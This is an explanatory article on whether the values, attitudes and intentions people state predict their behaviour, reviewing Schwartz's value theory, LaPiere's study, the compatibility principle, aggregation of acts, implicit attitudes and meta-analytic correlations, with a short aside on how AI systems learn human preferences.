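# Do the values people state in language predict what they do?

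## What do psychologists and economists mean by values, attitudes and preferences?

People say what they value in surveys, in conversation, on social media and, increasingly, in instructions to computers. Social psychologists have studied how well such statements predict behaviour for about ninety years. Economists ask a similar question when they compare what people say they would pay for something with what they do pay. Both disciplines use "value", "attitude" and "preference" in narrow senses that people don't usually distinguish in ordinary speech, but one example is enough to show the differences.

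Suppose Marta tells her friends that protecting the natural environment matters a great deal to her. She thinks eating less red meat is a good idea. On Monday she plans to order the lentil stew when she eats out on Friday. On Wednesday a market researcher shows her the restaurant's menu and she ticks the stew over the steak, but on Friday she orders the steak.

Marta's concern for nature is a value, which is a broad goal that a person treats as a guide across many situations. It is relevant to how she votes and heats her flat as well as to what she has for dinner. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind the best-known theory of values, adds that each person's values are ordered by importance and that almost any act involves several of them, so the trade-off between them guides behaviour. He also thinks people rarely have their values in mind when they make everyday decisions. They tend to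 become aware of a value when an act would serve it but damage another.

Marta's approval of eating less red meat is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular object, group, policy or action. Psychologists usually measure attitudes by asking people to complete a phrase on a scale from bad to good. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) gives the example "My avoiding red meat is…". Many researchers now split the rating in two, because a person can judge an act healthy or worthwhile and still find it unpleasant, as Marta may well do. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) points out that attitudes can be positive or negative while values are mostly positive, and that people in most countries rank the welfare of those close to them highest among their values and power lowest. A listener therefore learns very little from hearing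 that somebody values kindness, and would learn more from hearing what she ranks above it.

Her plan for Friday is an intention, a stated plan to perform a particular act. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, distinguish intentions to reach a goal, such as eating more sustainably, from intentions to do a specific thing that leads there, such as ordering the stew. An observer on Friday night can check only the specific kind against what she does.

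A preference, unlike a value or an attitude, is always comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a person's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, in answers, free text or instructions. Marta's tick on Wednesday is an example. An observer can also infer a preference from what she chooses, such as her order on Friday, and this is called a revealed preference.

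Economists have reasons to use both stated preferences and preferences inferred from behaviour. *The Role of Stated Preference Valuation Methods in Understanding Choices* (Hanley and Czajkowski, 2019) defends asking people directly, for instance whether they would vote for a larger local forest if it cost them a certain sum. Nobody can observe purchases of a forest that does not exist yet, and people may care about a place they never visit without showing it in their behaviour. The drawback of asking is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice has real consequences.

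In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by people's choices, without reference to mental states. By that definition Marta prefers steak, and there is no gap to explain. Most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the more common view now is that a preference is a mental state and a choice is evidence of it.

Revealed preferences can be misleading evidence of a person's actual interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) separate the two in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, and they calculate an example in which one person reveals two opposite preferences. Suppose an investment lowers well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 units one period later, and the investor gives half weight to everything that happens after today. Ahead of time, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the sum is −2 + 3 = +1 and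 she plans to invest. When the day comes, the loss counts in full and the gain still counts half, so the sum is −4 + 3 = −1 and she does not invest. Marta's stew could work the same way, with the steak she gives up as the loss.

Beshears and colleagues also report on four companies that changed the enrolment rules of their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were members six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, between 86% and 96% were members at that point. It is hard to read both sets of figures as measures of what the employees preferred.

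### The Schwartz values

Schwartz's model of personal values is the most widely used in psychology, according to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019). Schwartz derives its ten values from three things that any human group has to manage: the biological needs of its members, their dealings with one another, and the survival of the group. The right-hand column below gives examples from Skimina and colleagues of value-expressive behaviour, meaning acts that researchers chose because each should serve one particular value.

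| Value | Goal | An act that should express it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Learning something purely for the joy of it |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Doing something risky for the thrill |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Buying oneself things one does not need |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Working extra hard to impress the boss |
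| Power | Control over people and resources | Buying luxury clothes so that others notice |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Keeping off dark streets when alone at night |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break rules | Paying the full fare when one could dodge it |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Celebrating religious holidays |
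| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Looking after a sick friend |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Avoiding products that may harm the environment |

The order of the rows matters because the ten values form a circle, so universalism, in the bottom row, is next to self-direction, in the top row. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one act can serve both, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives the examples that pursuing one's own success (achievement) tends to get in the way of helping others who need it (benevolence), and that seeking novelty (stimulation) tends to come at the expense of old customs (tradition). People can care about both values in such a pair and pursue them at different times, but they can't easily serve both in a single act.

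Two broad oppositions sum up the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Marta's steak serves hedonism, and her concern for nature is a form of universalism. Her two goals therefore lie some way apart on the circle but are not direct opposites.

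The circle also gives researchers a testable prediction that if an attitude or behaviour is most strongly associated with one value, its association with the others should weaken step by step in both directions round the circle. Religiosity roughly fits this pattern, with its highest association with tradition and its lowest with hedonism. The overall structure has held up well, and Hanel and colleagues count replications in over 80 countries. The borders between the ten values are much less firm. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that only 30% of 49 samples that answered Schwartz's main survey separated all ten values cleanly, though 76% separated at least eight and merged no more than a neighbouring pair. This weakens the theory less than it might seem to, because Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that can be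 divided into as many values as is useful. A later version divides it into nineteen, with the protection of nature as a separate value.

That main survey, the Schwartz Value Survey or SVS, has 57 items. Each is an abstract term with a short explanation, such as equality (counted towards universalism) or wealth (counted towards power). Respondents first pick their most and least important items as anchors. They then rate every item as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The scale has more positive points than negative ones because pretests showed that people mostly use the positive side.

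Researchers usually centre the raw ratings before computing scores. They subtract the person's mean over all 57 items, *m*, from each rating, *x*, and then average *x* − *m* over the items that belong to each value. If Marta's ratings average 6 on the universalism items and 5.5 on all the items, her universalism score is +0.5. A neighbour who averages only 5 on universalism but 3.5 overall scores +1.5, and so counts as the stronger universalist.

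Schwartz recommends centring ratings, which means subtracting each person's mean rating from their scores, because people use rating scales differently and because, in his theory, relative importance drives behaviour. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that the mean may carry information too. Someone who rates everything low may care less about guiding principles, and centring removes that information. Centring can also change results a good deal. In a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) they discuss, the value of power correlated with the personality trait agreeableness at −.57 where researchers had centred the ratings and at −.25 where they had not. Two studies of values and conduct can therefore disagree partly because only one of them centred its ratings.

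### Four kinds of statement

A questionnaire rating is only one way of stating a value. The researcher chooses the words, and the respondent has to rate all 57, including ones they would never have thought of.

Researchers can ask people to describe their values in their own words. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues had 767 people complete the SVS and write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. One participant wrote about keeping a moral standing with everyone, working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive. The same person's centred SVS scores ranged from +0.88 for self-direction to −1.72 for power. Boyd and colleagues find no particularly strong values in those scores, which seems to underrate them, because a rating for power nearly two points below one's own average is fairly emphatic. The participant did not mention status or control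 over others in the essay. People describing what guides them do not usually list what they do not care about, but a questionnaire requires them to rate it. Across the whole sample, the themes of the essays correlated with the SVS scores in sensible directions (religious words with tradition, for example), though much more weakly than two measures of the same thing should.

The same team then analysed status updates from 130,828 Facebook users. Status updates are spontaneous, so nobody has asked the writer to state any values. The writer chooses the subject and the moment, and has an audience of friends in mind. If Marta never posts about the environment, she may not care about it, or she may think her friends have heard enough about it.

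People also state what they want in instructions to others, as when Marta asks an assistant, human or artificial, to book a table and order for her. Instructions tend to be narrow and leave out whatever the writer takes for granted. They also have consequences that the other kinds of statement lack. If Marta writes "nothing with meat", she will be served a meatless stew and have to eat it. This makes an instruction close to a choice, though she doesn't have to resist the smell of grilled meat while ordering.

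The same distinctions apply to how AI systems learn human values. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people for other people, and the model learns what people say they care about. Developers then collect preference comparisons, which are people's judgements of which of two AI answers is better, and train the model towards the favoured answers. Some also write down principles for how the model should behave and train it to follow them. Other systems, especially those that recommend videos or products, learn from records of behaviour such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Text and written principles are statements, clicks and purchases are choices, and preference comparisons have features of both, because the rater chooses between two answers but often doesn't have to live with either. The link between words and conduct therefore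 matters for AI. If it is weak, a system that learned from what Marta writes will keep ordering stew for her when she actually eats steak, and a system that learned from her restaurant bills will have no evidence that she minds eating it.

### How to read a correlation

Researchers express the strength of the link as a correlation, *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. An *r* of 1 means that one measure can be predicted exactly from the other, while an *r* of 0 means, for measures that follow the normal bell curve, that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Psychologists commonly follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large, but these labels give little idea of how often a prediction would be correct.

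A more concrete reading asks how often a person who is above the median on one measure is also above it on the other, or below it on both. If both measures jointly follow a normal distribution, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. After rescaling, one can plot people as a round cloud of points that is equally dense in every direction. Each median is then a straight line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines depends only on *r*. The share of people on the same side of both is the share of the circle that the two matching wedges take up. With no correlation the lines cross at right angles and the wedges cover half the circle. As *r* grows the wedges widen.

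If a value and a behaviour correlate at *r* = .10, the chance that a person falls on the same side of average on both is 53%, against 50% for a coin toss. The chance is 60% at .30, 68% at .54 and 75% at .70. At .30, then, about 40 people in 100 would fall on the opposite side from the one their questionnaire suggests. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) explain the same formula as the chance that two people picked at random keep their order on both measures. For comparison, Karl Pearson found in 1896 that the heights of fathers and sons correlated at .40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son about 63% of the time. The formula assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, which real behaviour rarely does (a diner either orders the steak or does not), so these percentages are only a guide.

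Measurement error also lowers *r*. The ten SVS scores have an average reliability of .61, where 1 would mean no random error. In standard measurement theory, a score with that reliability can correlate with behavior at no more than about .78, the square root of .61, even if the behavior is measured perfectly.

On this scale, attitudes predict behaviour moderately well, with an average correlation of about .30 in the studies that Conner and Norman pool, but Boyd and colleagues call the links between the usual measures of values and everyday behaviour tenuous. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues, however, that even an *r* of .05, which explains almost nothing about a single event, can have real consequences fairly soon as events add up. Marta's concern for nature may be visible in her diet over ten years even if it is almost useless for predicting what she eats this Friday.

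## How well do attitudes predict behaviour, and why did early studies find so little?

The psychologists who first measured attitudes, in the 1920s, assumed that attitudes guide behaviour, and their early results gave them no reason to doubt it. For example, divinity students liked the church more than other students did, and business people opposed the prohibition of alcohol more than Methodists did. But this was a weak test because it compared groups that everyone expected to differ. Nobody had checked whether an individual's answers predicted their behaviour.

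The sociologist Richard LaPiere published a more direct test in 1934. He had travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded whether hotels and restaurants served them. Prejudice against Asians was common at the time, yet only one of 251 establishments turned the couple away. Six months later LaPiere asked the same places by letter whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

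This does not show that attitudes and conduct are unrelated. The psychologist Ronald Dillehay pointed out in 1973 that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. An owner could have written the refusal, and a receptionist could have handed over the key. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues note in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* that LaPiere had asked what the establishments would do, so the replies were intentions. A correlation also requires variation in behaviour, and 250 of the 251 establishments behaved in the same way, which left almost nothing for an attitude to predict.

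LaPiere himself was criticising questionnaires. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that readers have commonly misinterpreted him. To him, a true attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way, and he complained that questionnaires measure something else. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes his remark that social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation". The same complaint would apply to a questionnaire about values.

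Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that the hoteliers may not have been inconsistent, because refusing a stranger by letter is easier than refusing two people standing at the desk. A strongly prejudiced hotelier would refuse both times and an unprejudiced one would accept both times, but a moderately prejudiced one would refuse only by letter. A 2012 replication by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson fits this reading. Bed and breakfasts declined or ignored emailed honeymoon bookings more often when the man writing had a male partner, but a different set of establishments accepted every phone request, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. Both groups were asked for a room, so the likeliest explanation is that refusing was more awkward by phone. A study by Ajzen and two co-authors fits Campbell's idea less well. It found that people who agreed to a hypothetical donation and then declined to pay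 a real one had attitudes just as favourable to donating as people who paid.

In a 1937 study, Stephen Corey avoided most of LaPiere's problems by asking people about their attitudes and then observing the same people's behaviour. He measured college students' attitudes towards cheating at the start of a semester, then gave them several chances to cheat by letting them mark their own tests. There was virtually no correlation between their attitudes and their cheating. One possible reason is that a student who disapproved of cheating but did badly on a test was more tempted to cheat than a tolerant student who knew the answers.

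By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with observed behaviour. Researchers had tried to use job satisfaction to predict absence from work, and attitudes towards unions to predict attendance at union meetings. Allan Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969 and reported that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". He doubted that people have stable underlying attitudes. Herbert Kelman objected in 1974 that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, which showed a stronger link. Most social psychologists nevertheless accepted that their field had a serious problem.

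### Matching the question to the act

An obvious possibility was that people hid their real attitudes. Researchers had long tried to get round this by disguising the purpose of their questionnaires or by measuring bodily reactions such as sweating palms and widening pupils. Few checked whether these methods predicted behaviour better than undisguised questionnaires. According to Ajzen and colleagues, the undisguised questionnaires predicted it better in the studies that did check.

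Other researchers thought that an attitude has separate parts for thinking, feeling and acting, and that the usual questionnaires measured only the feeling. Two studies tested this idea with similar methods but got very different results. Ostrom (1969) measured all three parts of people's attitudes towards the church and used them to predict acts such as attending services and giving money. The median correlation was .19. Kothandapani (1971) did the same with birth control, and the median correlation was .68. The results differed because Ostrom asked about the church in general and then looked at particular acts, while Kothandapani asked about using birth control and then looked at whether people used it. The division into three parts can't explain the difference, because both researchers used it.

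Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein turned this observation into a principle in 1977. Any act has four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. For Marta, the diner in the earlier example, the act to predict is ordering (action) the lentil stew (target) at her restaurant (context) on Friday (time). Compatibility is the match between a statement and an act in these four elements. "I like lentils" specifies only the target. Her approval of eating less red meat specifies an action and a target, but not a context or a time. To predict Friday's order, a researcher should ask her how good or bad it would be to order the stew at that restaurant on Friday.

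The principle requires only that the question and the behaviour be equally broad, so a broad question is right when the behaviour is broad. A researcher who wants to know how often Marta will eat meat over the next year, in any setting, should ask about exactly that rather than about Friday.

Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed the existing studies and graded how well each had matched its attitude measure to its behaviour. These grades correlated at .83 with the strength of the link between attitude and behaviour, but studies with well-matched measures may also have been better in other ways. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995), a meta-analysis, provides a cleaner test because it includes eight studies in which researchers varied the match and kept everything else the same. Attitudes towards the act itself correlated with the act at .54, while general attitudes towards its target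 correlated with the act at .13. These correlations mean that about 68% and 54% of people, respectively, would be on the same side of average for both attitude and behaviour.

Single studies with matched questions give similar figures. Manstead, Proffitt and Smart asked pregnant women about breast feeding rather than bottle feeding, and the women's attitudes correlated at .67 with how they reported feeding their babies in the first six weeks. Terry and O'Leary asked people what they thought of doing three sessions of exercise a week, each lasting 20 minutes or more, over the coming fortnight. Their attitudes correlated at .53 with what they reported two weeks later. For the use of four illegal drugs over six months, the correlations ranged from .35 to .58.

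A matched question predicts well, but only for one behaviour. A woman's attitude towards breast feeding may not predict much about how she will treat the child in other respects. Close matching also makes the result somewhat less informative, because asking people how good it would be to do something next week is close to asking whether they will do it. Even so, with a correlation of .54, many people rate an act highly and don't perform it.

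A value is a broad goal, so it leaves open the action, the context, the time and often much of the target. If the compatibility principle explains Wicker's near-zero correlations, a person's values should predict any single act poorly, even if the person is entirely sincere.

### Adding up many acts

Researchers can also match attitude to behaviour by keeping the attitude general and measuring a broader range of behaviour. The psychologist Louis Thurstone recognised in 1931 why this might be necessary, since two people can be equally favourable to something and show it in different ways. One churchgoer gives money, while another can't afford to but organises the picnic. A researcher who records only donations will conclude that the second person's attitude failed to predict her behaviour.

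Many early studies of racial prejudice had this weakness. In one, white participants watched a Black or a white person sign or refuse to sign a petition for longer library hours, and the researchers tested whether participants' general attitudes towards Black people predicted who followed the example. The attitudes did not predict this, which isn't surprising, because signing such a petition must depend a good deal on whether someone uses the library.

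In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen measured attitudes towards religion with several questionnaires and asked participants which of 100 religious acts they had performed. The attitude scores were mostly poor predictors of any single act, but their correlations with the total number of acts performed ranged from .61 to .71.

Weak correlations can add up to a strong one, as a short derivation shows. Let *A* be an attitude score, and let each of *k* acts have a score too. All the scores are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the covariance between any two equals their correlation. Let *r* be the mean correlation between the attitude and a single act, and *c* the mean correlation between two different acts.

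- The covariance of *A* with the sum of the acts is the total of *k* separate correlations, which is *kr*.
- The variance of the sum has two parts. Each act adds its own variance of 1, which makes *k*. Each act also adds its correlation with every other act, and as there are *k*(*k* − 1) of these terms, they make *k*(*k* − 1)*c*.
- A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *A* is 1.

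Hence

r(k) = kr / √(k + k(k − 1)c) = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

Suppose the attitude correlates on average at only .15 with each act, and the acts correlate with each other at .05. With 100 acts, the correlation between the attitude and the sum of the acts is (.15 × 10) / √(1 + 99 × .05) = 1.5 / 2.44, or about .61, which is the lower end of what Fishbein and Ajzen found.

| Number of acts | Correlation with the sum | Same side of average on both |
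|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 | 55% |
| 10 | .39 | 63% |
| 30 | .52 | 68% |
| 100 | .61 | 71% |
| No limit | .67 | 73% |

Most of the gain comes early. The correlation can't exceed the ceiling in the last row, *r*/√*c*, because aggregation removes only the causes specific to each act. If the attitude were the only cause the acts shared, they would correlate with each other at .15 × .15 = .0225, and the sum of enough acts would correlate almost perfectly with the attitude. In the example they correlate at .05, so they must share something else. For religious acts, this could be a devout family or a nearby church. The effects of these shared causes add up across acts, just as the attitude's effects do.

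Errors in people's reports can build up in the same way. Fishbein and Ajzen's participants reported their own acts, and someone who thinks of herself as religious may more readily remember praying or giving to charity. Psychologists use the term single-source inflation for the extra correlation that arises when both measures rely on the same person's reports. Suppose the true correlation with each act is .10 and self-report raises it to .15, a difference too small to notice in a single act. With *c* unchanged at .05, the correlation with the sum of 100 acts rises from .41 to .61.

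But self-report can't be the whole explanation, because aggregation also raises the correlation when researchers record what people do. Sivacek and Crano (1982) asked students for their attitudes to a proposed compulsory exam at their university, then recorded whether each student signed a petition against it, volunteered to help the campaign, and pledged hours of work. Attitudes correlated with the individual acts at between .34 and .43, and at .60 with a scale that combined all three.

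Ajzen and colleagues argue that aggregating different behaviours makes a measure broader as well as more reliable. Recording the same act a hundred times would give a very reliable measure of that act, but a measure of discrimination against the mentally ill, for example, has to cover hiring, renting, befriending and much else. Hepler and Albarracín used very broad measures of both attitudes and behaviour. They averaged people's liking for 16 unrelated things, including taxidermy, politics and soccer, and found that this average predicted how many different everyday activities the participants reported.

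### How strong is the link on average?

Kraus pooled 88 studies in which attitudes were measured before the behaviour and found a mean correlation of .38. In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005) pooled 797 studies and found a correlation of .41 for behaviour of average difficulty, performed under average social pressure. Both correlations are a little higher than the roughly .30 that Conner and Norman give.

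Correlations of .38 and .41 mean that attitude and behaviour fall on the same side of average for about 62 or 63 people in 100. Wicker's upper limit of .30 corresponds to 60, so the modern averages are only slightly more useful for predicting what an individual will do. They are higher partly because the later reviews include studies that matched the attitude question to the behaviour, while Wicker mostly looked at general attitudes and particular acts. The more important advance is in knowing which attitudes predict which behaviour, since correlations in individual studies range from −.20 to .73.

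Some published averages are much higher because the researchers corrected them for measurement error. Kim and Hunter (1993) found an average correlation of .47 before correction and .79 after it. The corrected figure estimates how closely attitudes and behaviour would correlate if both were measured perfectly. That is useful for understanding human psychology, but the uncorrected .47 is the relevant figure for predictions made from real questionnaires.

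The correlation between attitudes and behaviour also depends on how researchers measure behaviour and whom they study. Kraus found higher correlations where participants reported their own behaviour and where they were not students. Self-reports may therefore exaggerate how well attitudes predict behaviour, while psychology experiments, many of which use students, may understate it.

Wallace and colleagues found that social pressure and difficulty both weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour. Nearly everyone under strong pressure to finish school will finish it, including those who hate it, so their attitudes do little to predict who finishes. When an act is very difficult, even people who want to do it often fail. Ajzen and colleagues interpret the difficulty result differently. One of the difficult behaviours is having an abortion, which involves finding a provider, paying, and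 taking time off work. A general opinion about abortion is a poor match for those steps, so part of the apparent effect of difficulty may come from low compatibility between the attitude and the behaviour.

### Why some attitudes predict better than others

Even with equally well-matched questions, some people's attitudes predict their behaviour far better than other people's. In Sivacek and Crano's study of the exam, the students differed in how much the plan would affect them. Among the third with the least at stake, attitudes correlated with the single acts between .24 and .42. Among the third with the most at stake, those correlations were between .60 and .74, and the correlation with the combined scale was .82. Even if almost every student called the exam a bad idea, those who would have to sit it were more likely to act according to how bad they thought it was.

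Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people form them through direct experience. Regan and Fazio (1977) introduced participants to five types of puzzle. Some participants worked on the puzzles, while others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. Everyone then rated how interesting each type was and had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. The ratings correlated with the two measures of play at .51 and .54 among those who had tried the puzzles, and at .22 and .20 among those who had only read about them.

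That difference is fairly typical. Kraus looked at five features of attitudes, including certainty, stability and direct experience, and found an average gain of *q* = .39. (The statistic *q* is the difference between two correlations after a transformation that stretches the scale towards its ends.) A gain of this size would raise a correlation from .20 to about .53. Whether a person tends to adapt to the people around them made a smaller difference, with a *q* of .29.

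Having tried the puzzles might help in two ways. It might make the attitude more likely to come to mind when the person acts, or it might make her more likely to reach the same verdict again if she has forgotten it. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) tested both explanations in a meta-analysis of 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. It included only studies in which people formed attitudes towards something unfamiliar, because with familiar things it is hard to tell what causes what. Somebody who eats lentils every day will have a ready opinion of them, but that opinion need not be what keeps her eating them.

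Attitudes predicted later behaviour better when they were easy to recall and when they were stable. Direct experience made attitudes more predictive by making them easier to recall, and so did having to report them repeatedly. Stability depended on other things:

- People who were confident in their attitude had less reason to think it through again.
- People whose attitude came from information relevant to the act found the same information still relevant when they acted.
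- People who had heard only one side, or whom the researchers had led to think about only one side, had no opposing considerations to bring up later.

The last of these is less reliable outside the laboratory, where people also encounter reasons for the opposite view. If Marta has read only about the environmental damage that beef does, her attitude may be very stable until Friday, when she sees a plate of steak and is tempted to eat it.

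It is less clear that direct experience improves prediction by making attitudes easier to recall. Doll and Ajzen (1992) had people try out video games and found that the experience made their attitudes easier to recall and more stable, but that the stability explained the better prediction. Ajzen and colleagues, who include Albarracín, cite the 2006 meta-analysis in support of stability, although the explanation given in its own summary is ease of recall. Ease of recall and stability tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate.

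Russell Fazio's MODE model ("motivation and opportunity as determinants") is the most detailed account of how a general attitude could affect a particular act. It describes two ways an attitude can lead to behaviour. Fazio defines an attitude as a link in memory between an object and a good or bad evaluation. A strong attitude is a strong link, and researchers measure that strength by how quickly a person answers a question about the object.

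If Marta has the time and desire to think about her order, she can deliberately recall her attitude towards meat, even if it is weak. The attitude then affects what she notices. If she disapproves of meat, she will pay more attention to its drawbacks, so ordering the steak will seem worse. If she is tired, or deep in conversation when the waiter arrives, she will not make the effort to recall her attitude, and it can influence her only if it is strong enough to come to mind by itself. Otherwise she will respond to whatever stands out, such as the smell from the next table or the first dish on the list.

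Fazio and Williams used the 1984 American presidential election to test whether stronger attitudes predict behaviour better. Several months before the vote, they asked people about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale and timed the answers. Attitudes predicted the vote better for people who answered quickly than for those who answered slowly.

There are three objections to the MODE model. First, John Bargh and colleagues found that all attitudes come to mind automatically, including weak ones. Fazio disputes their reading of the data, and his model requires only that strong attitudes come to mind more easily than weak ones. Second, the model predicts that ease of recall should matter most when people act without thinking, but most of the tests concern choices they had time to think about, such as votes and purchases. The third objection, from Ajzen and colleagues, seems the most damaging. People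 presumably have strong attitudes towards their jobs and trade unions, and think about both often. If the strength of an attitude were the main influence on how well it predicts behaviour, the old studies of absence from work and attendance at union meetings should have found high correlations. They didn't, and compatibility explains why more easily than the MODE model does.

### Implicit attitudes

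The idea that attitudes can come to mind unbidden led psychologists to try to measure them without asking. This revived the old suspicion that people hide what they think, especially about race, and added the possibility that they might not know it themselves. In the best-known method, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), participants use a keyboard to sort faces and positive or negative words into categories (Dolan, 2026, *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*). If a person is quicker to pair Black faces with negative words than to pair white faces with them, researchers take the difference as a sign of a negative automatic association, or implicit attitude. An explicit attitude is what the person reports when asked.

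According to the MODE model, implicit attitudes should predict behaviour that people don't control, and explicit attitudes should predict what they do deliberately. Some early experiments supported this. Implicit measures of prejudice were better than questionnaires at predicting how much white participants blinked and made eye contact with a Black person, or whether they handed the person a pen or put it on the table. Correlations in such studies ranged from .25 to .48.

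Larger reviews have been less encouraging. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald et al., 2009) pooled 122 research reports and found that the IAT correlated at .27 with behaviour, judgements and bodily reactions. Explicit attitudes correlated at .36, but less strongly on socially sensitive topics, where people may adjust their answers. Oswald and colleagues (2013) looked at race and ethnicity and found correlations of only .14 for implicit attitudes and .19 for explicit ones.

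Compatibility explains some of the disagreement here too. Researchers in this field usually measure prejudice towards a whole group and try to predict one particular act. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) found that implicit measures correlated with behaviour at .37 in studies that used standard tests and matched them closely to the behaviour, among other good practices, but at .02 in studies that did none of this. These figures are based on only 13 and 6 results, respectively, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Gawronski (2019) concludes that there was never any reason to expect a strong link between implicit bias and behaviour under all conditions.

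Implicit and explicit attitudes can seem to agree more closely when they are measured in the same way. Keith Payne and colleagues showed people Black and white faces alongside Chinese characters. For the implicit measure, participants rated the characters, on the theory that their feelings about the face would affect the rating. For the explicit measure, they rated the faces. The two measures correlated at .64, while ordinary questionnaires about race correlated with the implicit measure at only about .25. Much of the supposed gap between what people say and what they feel may come from measuring the two differently, such as with a questionnaire and a sorting task.

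It is also doubtful that the IAT measures automatic reactions. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used…* (Dolan, September 2026) reports an analysis of about 109,000 test sessions on 39 topics, in which scores reflected people's deliberate efforts to avoid mistakes more than their automatic associations.

In the most recent large synthesis, *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior*, Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton (2025) analysed 1,108 studies. They found that implicit and explicit attitudes both have small effects on behaviour, and that explicit attitudes have the larger effect. These effects cannot be compared directly with the .38 and .41 of the older reviews, which are simple correlations. Phipps and colleagues estimate unique effects, meaning what one kind of attitude contributes after the analysis accounts for the other, so predictive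 power that the two share counts towards neither.

The averages from Greenwald and colleagues show how much difference this makes. With two predictors, the standardised unique effect of the first is

(r₁ − r₂s) / (1 − s²)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of the two predictors with behaviour and *s* is their correlation with each other. With .36 for explicit attitudes, .27 for implicit ones and *s* = .25, the unique effects are about .31 and .20. The overlap thus explains part of the drop but not all of it. Phipps and colleagues also correct their averages for bias, which in a meta-analysis usually means allowing for weak results that never reached a journal. And they include only studies that measured both kinds of attitude, many of which concern subjects like prejudice, where the correlations were low to begin with. Kurdi and colleagues, who studied behaviour towards social groups,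 had already found unique effects as low as .14 for implicit and .11 for explicit attitudes.

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) found the opposite, a very large effect of explicit attitudes. Sceptics and defenders of implicit measures designed the study together, using laboratory tests of discrimination with 2,114 white Americans. Self-reported attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and the implicit measures added about 2.5%. The 45% corresponds to a correlation of about .67, far above anything in the earlier reviews of prejudice.

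Most of the difference probably comes from the statistics. The researchers' models remove measurement error, and their measures of discrimination contained a lot of it. For example, if the behaviour had a reliability of .20 and the questionnaire .80, a correlation of .67 between error-free scores would appear in the raw data as .67 × √(.20 × .80), or about .27. So the study is good evidence that people who admit to prejudice tend to discriminate, and that asking people about their prejudice predicts discrimination better than timing their responses does. It doesn't show that a questionnaire can identify who will discriminate on a given occasion.

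Both recent studies also provide evidence on the MODE model's prediction that implicit attitudes should matter more when people have less control. The joint study found some support for it, as implicit measures predicted behaviour better among people with weaker self-control or less desire to avoid prejudice. Phipps and colleagues compared behaviours under more and less conscious control across their whole collection, along with many other conditions, and found few systematic differences. Results still varied widely from study to study after they accounted for all these conditions.

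## Do people do what they say they will do?

When someone states an intention to do a specific thing and then doesn't do it, Ajzen and colleagues call this literal inconsistency. For example, Marta might say on Monday that she will order the lentil stew on Friday and then order the steak. A gap between a person's attitude and her behaviour doesn't mean she has failed to do what she said she would, because she can approve of exercise for years without ever planning to do any.

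Psychologists study this by asking people whether they intend to do something specific, such as going to the gym twice in the next week, and later checking whether they did. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses, covering 422 studies and 82,107 people, and found an average correlation of .53 between intention and behaviour. More recent estimates are lower. Conner and Norman averaged six meta-analyses covering 465 studies and got .42, and *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a 2025 meta-analysis of exercise alone, gives .41 across 109 samples. At a correlation of .42, about 64 people in 100 are either above average on both intention and behaviour or below average on both, compared with 60 for attitudes, whose correlation with behaviour is .30.

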